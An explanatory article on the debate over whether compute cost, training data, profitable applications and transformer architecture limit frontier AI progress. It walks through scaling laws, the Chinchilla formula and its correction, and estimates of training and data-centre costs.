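# Cost, data, applications and architecture as limits on frontier AI progress in the mid-2020s

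## The argument that four things limit AI progress

From 2024 on, some journalists, investors and researchers argued that four things were limiting progress in artificial intelligence: the cost of building and running models, the supply of human-written text to train them on, the shortage of uses that customers will pay for, and the models' basic design. The argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some who make the argument expect progress to stop, while others expect it only to slow down or get more expensive. Much of the public disagreement over whether AI has "hit a wall" comes from people treating these predictions as the same.

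### How developers build and run a frontier model

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are chunks a little shorter than a word on average. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. When a transformer processes a token, it can draw directly on all the tokens before it, so a word many pages back can still affect the next prediction.

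Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and 0.05 gives about 3.0. The loss is the average penalty over a great many tokens. The program works out how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The network learns things like grammar and geography, without labels or explanations, to the extent that they help it predict the next token.

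Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, called compute and counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, it takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, FLOP. Chips do this work in parallel for weeks or months. Reuters reported in *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) that such a run can cost tens of millions of dollars, that hardware failures are a constant risk, and that researchers may not know how good the model is until the run ends.

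A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Post-training turns the model into a usable product. In 2024 OpenAI spent months post-training one model, which included feeding in human judgments of its responses and adjusting its tone, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a Bloomberg story from that November reprinted by NDTV. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out many intermediate tokens before they answer. The reward for these models comes largely from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.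 OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024.

Running a trained model is called inference. Each token the model writes takes another pass through the network, which requires about two operations per parameter, or about 350 billion operations for a model the size of GPT-3. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, and the cost grows with the length of the output. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens to reach an answer costs roughly a hundred times as much to run as the same model giving a 100-token reply.

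### Why developers came to rely on scale

Most research ideas fail, and nobody can say in advance which ones will work, but the gains from scale looked predictable. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow together. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, a newsletter article from November 2024, likens these scaling laws to Moore's law, the old rule about how fast computer chips improve, in that both combine an observation about the past with a prediction. A laboratory could train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate how far a much larger model would lower the loss before paying for it, so companies could budget for progress. Lower loss also brought skills that nobody had set out to teach. GPT-3, for example, could translate or write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

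However, the curve tracks prediction error, not how a reduction in error translates into useful ability. No theory has ever implied that the curve must continue, either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 paper, acknowledged this in a podcast interview in November 2024. He called "laws" a misnomer for "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain they would.

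### The four limits as their proponents describe them

The cost argument is that if each improvement in AI models costs more than the last, developers will eventually stop paying for the next one. Amodei has put the cost of training a leading model at $100 million in 2024 and expected it to reach $100 billion in the coming years. Bloomberg's reporters worried that, at such prices, modest improvements may not justify the expense of building and operating a new model. Chips are also scarce, so a developer who commits them to one giant training run has fewer left for customers and other experiments.

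Data is a limit because developers have already used the text that was easy to get. Each larger model needs more text for pretraining, but the stock of good human writing grows slowly. Reuters even stated that AI models had exhausted all the easily accessible data in the world. The substitutes have drawbacks. Publishers charge for licences. Companies hire people with graduate degrees to write and label material in their subjects, but these experts work slowly. Model-generated text is cheap, but Lila Tretikov of the investment firm New Enterprise Associates told Bloomberg that it is hard to get unique, high-quality data that way without human guidance. Without fresh text, extra compute improves models less and less.

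The shortage of profitable applications could slow progress even while the technology kept improving, because investors fund each new model for the income they expect from it. This worry has outlasted the others in the business press. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies about AI and found savings well below what they had projected, though most of them planned to spend more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the question of whether the spending will show up in revenue "the most fair criticism" of the moment. Axios adds that the disappointed companies are early adopters and that most of the economy has barely started using AI.

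The architecture argument is that a transformer trained to predict text lacks something that more text and compute will not supply. In 2024, Platformer listed the usual symptoms: models failed to grasp cause and effect, stumbled on multi-step reasoning, got facts wrong and lacked knowledge of the real world. It also noted that high benchmark scores could come from gaming the benchmarks. If the argument is right, spending on scale is misdirected and progress has to wait for a new idea, whose timing nobody can predict. Parts of the list are now out of date, especially multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models were developed to improve.

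Later sections test each limit against measurements. Cost and revenue figures can change within a year, so the date of a claim matters.

### Where the argument came from

The argument about architecture is the oldest of the four. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. He argued that the scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, that they measured something short of real understanding, and that neural networks needed to be combined with older, rule-based methods. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was a large advance on GPT-3, which made the headline look wrong, but Marcus kept to his underlying claim. He took reports of disappointing models in November 2024 as confirmation, though by then he was writing more about "diminishing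 returns" than about a wall.

Christopher Mims, a business columnist at The Wall Street Journal, made the best-known early version of the economic argument in his 2024 column "The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam". *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?* (Pethokoukis, 2024) summarizes Mims's reasons. Companies had already trained on most of the available internet, so further gains might be incremental. The best models were converging on similar scores and free ones were catching up, which threatened to turn AI into a commodity. Spending on chips exceeded revenue. Many workers had tried AI, but far fewer relied on it or paid for it. These reasons don't include architecture, and Mims mostly doubted whether the business could support the pace.

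Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, took the points seriously but thought the conclusion premature. He cites mixed figures from the bank Goldman Sachs. Under 5% of US firms were using generative AI at the time, well below the level that would lift productivity across the economy, and the bank expected it to add at most 0.1 percentage points to annual US productivity growth until 2027. Yet half of the chief information officers it surveyed expected to spend at least 5% of their technology budgets on generative AI within three years, against 12% who planned to do so in the coming year. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that generative AI had helped cut its sales and marketing spending by 11% in one quarter. As Mims himself observed, new technologies are normally adopted slowly, so the low figures of 2024 could not show whether demand was weak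 or had not yet had time to grow.

In November 2024 three news organisations reported within days of each other that leading laboratories were getting less from scale than they had hoped. The Information, a technology publication, reported on Orion, OpenAI's name for its next large model. Altman had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used or tested Orion said that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. Reuters then reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence and had been one of the leading advocates of scaling, said the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

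Bloomberg's story, as published by NDTV, also reported problems at Google and Anthropic. An upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. Two people attributed Orion's weak coding partly to a lack of code to train on. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work.

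These accounts rely on anonymous insiders, so it is hard to judge how representative the disappointments were. But they agree across three newsrooms and three laboratories, which gives them some weight, as does OpenAI's release of Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5, the name the industry had expected for its next big step. Google's spokesperson said the company was pleased with Gemini's progress, and Altman posted "There is no wall". The executives had reasons to sound confident. Platformer noted that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, though it judged the company less prone to hype than its rivals.

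Using more computation at inference offered an alternative to larger pretraining runs. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds per hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game with clear rules, and a gain that large may not carry over to writing or law. The principle did carry over in part, so developers could improve performance at inference when pretraining gave smaller gains. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* suggested that companies might well do both, continuing to enlarge models despite the smaller gains.

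Sutskever argued that data limits progress in a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver in December 2024. He said that compute keeps growing because chips, methods and data centres keep improving, but that data does not, since "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel, said that the field had reached "peak data", and concluded that pretraining in its familiar form would end. He also named agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), synthetic data and extra compute at inference as possible successors, which people who quote the talk as a prediction of stagnation tend to leave out.

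Ilya Sutskever has argued that scaling without new ideas gives less than it used to, though his dates for the age of scaling have changed. In November 2024 he told Reuters that it was the 2010s. A year later, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he placed it between 2020 and 2025, give or take a few years, with a new age of research from 2026. He also had an interest in the claim, since his company was built on finding an alternative to scaling.

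### The AI100 report of November 2026

The fullest recent statement of the argument comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reprints the panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", and that the frontier is shifting toward reasoning and compute at inference.

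Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel looks to better algorithms, more modestly sized models and longer reasoning for the next gains, because new high-quality data is short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way." Investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, yet the effect of AI shows up neither in macroeconomic data nor in companies' returns.

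The 2021 panel raises three of the four limits, but it raises the fourth, architecture, only weakly. It asks for better algorithms, which is a milder claim than calling the transformer a dead end. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, said the talk would address why AI insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. By that account, the panel erred on the side of caution.

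The AI100 panel calls the pace of AI progress over the past five years unprecedented and writes that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, fields once thought beyond its reach. The panel leaves open whether that pace will last, but writes that if it does, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. The panel's conclusion that scaling is limited is one of several, and developers have been finding other ways to make progress.

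### Three meanings of "hitting a wall"

People who say that AI is hitting a wall may mean that progress will stop, that it will slow down, or that it will continue at a rising price. These claims need different evidence. Progress has stopped if new models are no better than old ones, and it has slowed if the gains are smaller than in an earlier period of the same length. A rising price shows up only in the cost of each gain, since the gains may arrive as regularly as before.

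As a hypothetical example, suppose that each step of improvement takes ten times the compute of the step before. A developer who raises compute tenfold every two years gets a step every two years, so progress doesn't slow even though each step costs ten times as much as the last. If the developer can afford a tenfold rise only every four years, the steps come half as often, and if the budget stops growing, the steps that come from compute stop too. But if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result tenfold every two years, a fixed budget still produces a step every two years.

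Much of the 2024 evidence suggests that progress slowed rather than stopped. Orion was better than its predecessors, but by a smaller margin than OpenAI had come to expect. The complaint about Claude 3.5 Opus was that its gains were poor for the cost. Sutskever came closest to describing a halt when he spoke of a plateau, but he meant only scaled-up pretraining. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Bloomberg that models would keep improving but that the earlier, very fast progress "just wasn't sustainable". Altman denied a halt when he said "There is no wall", which is compatible with everything the anonymous insiders said.

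Some optimists and sceptics also agree that costs are rising. Amodei expects training runs to cost a thousand times more and bets that scaling will continue anyway. Mims expected similar costs but doubted that customers would get enough value from AI to keep paying them.

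## What more computing power and data buy

Both sides of the argument expect costs to keep rising, so a great deal depends on how much each increase in compute improves models. Scaling laws describe the improvement in loss as a power law, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss, or part of it, by another fixed factor.

### The first scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) persuaded developers to rely on scale. It reported results for transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When a model was the best size for its compute budget, C, its loss was proportional to C^(−0.050). Ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from this trend at the largest scales they tried, though they noted that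 the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most developers followed this advice, so GPT-3 and several even larger models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training tokens should grow at the same rate, each a little over threefold for ten times the compute. They traced the disagreement partly to the training schedule. Training makes large adjustments to the parameters early on and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for every run and measured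 some losses partway through, when the adjustments were still large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, and skewed the advice towards larger models.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had four times the parameters and under a quarter of the tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests and was cheaper to run because it was smaller.

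Chinchilla's results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more tokens, which makes training less efficient but the model cheaper to run.

### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

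Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, the only part that scale can remove.

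The 2022 paper's published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original β of 0.2849 was low enough to imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the 20 that Chinchilla used and the 2022 paper's two other methods of estimating the ratio. The corrected constants give about 20.

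The program that fitted the original constants had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the remaining improvements look too small to pursue. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The printed version also rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed that the reported margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

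The new constants are also uncertain. B has a standard error of 1,293, though the exponents are much more precise, with standard errors of about 0.02 each. The practical advice seems sound, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis with various changes and confirmed it.

### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a fixed compute budget C fixes the product of N and D. The best split comes when one per cent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. The reducible loss is then proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.178) with the corrected constants. The table shows the best split for each budget, starting from Chinchilla's.

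| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 238 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 774 billion | 12.7 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and a hundred times cuts it by 56%. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute, or 88 times with the uncorrected constants. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times the compute each. By the formula, a step of that size cuts the reducible loss of a model with the best split by slightly more than half.

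The total loss falls much less, by under 3% for the first tenfold increase in compute and by 4.4% for a hundredfold increase. No amount of compute could halve it, because E alone is more than nine tenths of the total. The gains also diminish. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035, but the second takes ten times as much extra compute, so each extra FLOP lowers the loss by about a fifteenth as much.

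Under the scaling formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so more compute never stops helping. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also concludes that, under scaling laws in general, greater scale keeps bringing improvements. Improvement would stop only for a reason outside the formula, such as running out of money.

It could also come from a shortage of text. Suppose a developer has only the 1.3 trillion tokens in the table's first row and spends all further compute on larger models. The data penalty stays at 0.076, so the loss can never get below 1.894, however large the model. The balanced run with 100 times the compute gets below that, but needs more than nine times the text. The real situation may be worse. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on repeated passes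 over small, fixed collections of text and found that the penalty for scarce data grew with model size, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it doesn't depend on model size.

The lower rows of the table also extrapolate far beyond the evidence. In the experiments where Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute in advance, the largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 200,000 times less than in the last row. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those fitted to small models are unreliable. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which size and data interact. On one set of runs, its error on models larger than those it was fitted to was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but it was barely better for the largest extrapolations. The table is therefore a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the loss of any particular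 future model.

### Where the exponents come from

For years nobody could explain the values of the exponents. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found power laws in several kinds of neural network and wrote that the exponents were "yet to be explained by theoretical work". A better network design might make scaling much cheaper if the exponents come from the design, but probably won't if they come from language itself.

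Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that the statistics of language determine the exponent in the scaling law for data. A model can learn how a token depends on another one 30 places earlier only if its training text has enough examples to distinguish the link from chance. With P training tokens, chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√P. The links weaken with distance n, roughly as n^(−δ). Setting the two equal gives the longest distance over which the model can learn these links, which grows as P^(1/(2δ)).

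As the number of preceding tokens n grows, the next token becomes easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor roughly as n^(−γ). Together, the two relations imply that the reducible loss should fall as P^(−γ/(2δ)). Both exponents are properties of the text that researchers can measure separately from the scaling curve.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured them on two collections. The formula gives an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles, which means that ten times the data cuts the reducible loss by 35% for TinyStories and 28% for Wikipedia. They then trained transformers on growing portions of each collection, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. The test is strong because the prediction had no constants left to adjust, but it was small. The models could use only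 a few tens of tokens of context, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Both exponents are also well below Chinchilla's β, though they are not quite comparable with it, because the models in this study were short of data but not of size or compute.

If the theory holds at larger scale, many network designs would share the same exponent, and a better design would lower the whole curve without making it steeper. Forethought describes past algorithmic progress the same way. Each year's improvements cut the compute needed for a given result, but the next gain still takes as large a multiple of compute as before. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open the possibility that an undiscovered design could do better. In simple artificial languages, one older type of network already learns from less data than their theory predicts.

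### Loss and ability

Developers and their customers care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.001 × ln 9, or 0.0022. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 24 times as much.

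As loss falls, test scores usually change little at first, then rise steeply, then level off near the top. The same fall in loss can therefore barely change the score on one test and raise it a lot on another. Small gains in accuracy per step can also become large gains on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 37% of the time.

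These effects may get stronger near the floor. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, notes that nobody knows where the floor lies for real data, and argues that as models approach it, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger leaps in ability. This is plausible because once a model has mastered the easy tokens, the remaining reducible loss comes from tokens that take knowledge or reasoning to predict. OpenAI's own models fit the idea. On its in-house test, GPT-4, a good chatbot, had a loss of about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. But nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so a developer can use a scaling law to budget for a lower loss but not to predict the abilities that will come with it.

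Models can also become more capable without their loss falling. Reasoning training doesn't change the pretraining loss. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while post-training brought large gains. Google DeepMind researchers quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* say that a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate.

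### Whether cheaper models catch up

If each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before, a developer with little money might close in on the leaders. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models this with two developers that each start with $1,000 for training. One spends the same amount every year, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore still grows nearly fourfold a year, compared with fourteenfold for the big spender.

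The gap in loss widens at first, then narrows as both models approach the same floor. With these numbers, it peaks after about 3.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues used the exponent from the uncorrected Chinchilla fit. The corrected exponent puts the peak at about 2.9 years, which helps their case slightly. They also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. By their formula, and with the losses in the table, the judge needs about 50 tokens for the first two models and about 114 for the last two.

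Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel, reaches a similar view from released models. Hooker (2024), *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. Her 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, goes further and argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the essay's examples include two models with 8 billion parameters that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 beats Falcon, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

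The two models differed less in compute than in parameters, though. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so the small model took about a fifth of the large one's compute despite having about a twentieth of its parameters. The Chinchilla formula still predicts a loss about 0.09 lower for Falcon. Llama 3 probably did better because of factors the formula holds constant, such as data quality and post-training. Hooker's examples are good evidence that methods can outweigh scale, but they don't show that increasing scale no longer improves models. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, built at the same time with the same methods, was clearly better than the 8-billion one.

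GPT-4.5, previously known as Orion, is weaker evidence for the benefits of scale. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI told the newsletter Transformer he believes OpenAI itself considered this much larger model worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A developer that spends more on pretraining can still end up with a worse model than a rival that does better post-training.

Gundlach and colleagues call their data on catching up inconclusive overall. The best model available for between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came remarkably close to the best model at any price. But the gap in test scores between models of a fixed size and the leaders seemed to stay the same or grow. That is consistent with their calculation that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, but it is not yet evidence of catching up.

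The calculation assumes that all models are learning to predict the same text and that average loss captures what matters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may break the first assumption, because a model can then learn things that human text does not contain. The second assumption fails when a rare skill is valuable, as in the arithmetic example, and in contests where a small edge decides who wins.

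According to a Japanese-language story on HeadTopics, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a rival can match a recent OpenAI model in pretraining. The difference between 0.819 and 0.76, where OpenAI's mathematical results began, is small, but according to OpenAI, AI gained some of its most valuable abilities in that range. The comparison is loose because the models also differ in post-training, and Microsoft is a well-funded developer.

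The catch-up argument is right that older abilities become available in smaller and cheaper models. It is much weaker as a claim that the leaders' advantage will disappear, because the leaders may still be the only ones with the abilities customers will pay most for, even as the gap in loss shrinks. A developer deciding whether to buy the next tenfold increase in compute has to guess what those abilities will be worth and how long rivals will lack them.

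## The cost of training a frontier model

The cost of the next tenfold increase in compute depends mainly on how many chips a developer needs, how long it uses them, and what it pays to connect, house and power them. Published figures for the cost of training a leading model range from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, largely because some cover one training run while others add the research behind it or the whole data centre.

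### The parts of the bill

Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, or on similar chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, is the usual unit for comparing them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

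In 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000 to buy and about $2 an hour to rent, so renting one continuously for 20 months cost about as much as buying it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, whereas Google and Meta own most of theirs. Rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as supply tightened, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The fast memory that feeds data to the processor made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

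The chips in a training run work together on one model, so they have to exchange results constantly over a very fast network. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on estimates by the broker Bernstein, puts network switches at about 3% of a data centre's budget and three other kinds of networking equipment at 2–3% each. Together these make up about a tenth of the budget.

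Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI modelled a US site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of servers, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It assumed that the servers draw 71% of their rated power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then comes to about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the site's total annual cost of $8.5 billion. If the price of electricity doubled, the site would cost only 7% more. Developers can therefore afford expensive power, but they can't always get enough of it at one site.

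Salaries are also a large expense, but compute is a larger one. The table shows how three developers divided their spending, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections, which don't separate staff from other costs.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
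|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

### Purchase cost and amortised cost

The purchase cost of a data centre is what its owner pays up front. The amortised cost spreads that sum over the equipment's useful life and adds a return for investors. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site costs $38 billion to build, but its amortised cost is $8.5 billion a year, including $0.9 billion of running costs. Each year's cost includes 24% of the price of servers and networking and 13% of the price of buildings, which last longer. The annual total would be about $13 billion if the chips became obsolete after three years, and about $7 billion if they lasted seven.

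The cost of a single run can likewise be accurately described as the price of the cluster or as the much smaller cost of using it for the length of the run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI policy, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3–5 billion to buy. A 100-day run takes up 27% of a year, so at an annual charge of 24% of the purchase price, it costs 6.6% of that price, or about $200–330 million. Renting 100,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $480 million, because the rent also covers electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit.

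The amortised cost is the better measure of what one model costs, because the developer can use the chips for something else afterwards. But the purchase cost determines how much money the industry has to raise, because somebody must pay it before the first run can start.

### How the cost of a run has grown

The standard historical estimate comes from "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models", a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. It tracked the amortised cost of hardware and energy for final training runs, which produce the released models. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that this cost has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

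The compute used in these runs has grown faster than their cost. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so cost growth of 3.5 times a year implies compute growth of about 4.6 times a year, which agrees well with Epoch's estimate. Better chips therefore account for only a small part of the growth, and the rest comes from higher spending by developers.

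Cost estimates for the newest models are rougher because leading developers no longer publish the details. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for each frontier model of 2026 and projections of $1–3 billion for late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes that a training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and that compute per run grows 2.5-fold a year. In its scenarios, a run costs $18 billion by 2030 if the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or $38 billion if a memory shortage limits the fall to 10%.

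The largest training run doesn't grow every year. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. This was partly because OpenAI was using much of its compute elsewhere.

### Final runs, experiments and customers

Before a final run, developers test ideas at small and medium scale, generate training data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's compute went to this work in 2024. OpenAI had shown investors documents listing $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion on research and training together.

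The final training runs for OpenAI's models of that period, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $0.5 billion, and GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, and values near the middle of those ranges give about $400 million. About 7% of OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill went to final runs, 26% to serving users and 66% to experiments and other research. These shares are approximate because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter.

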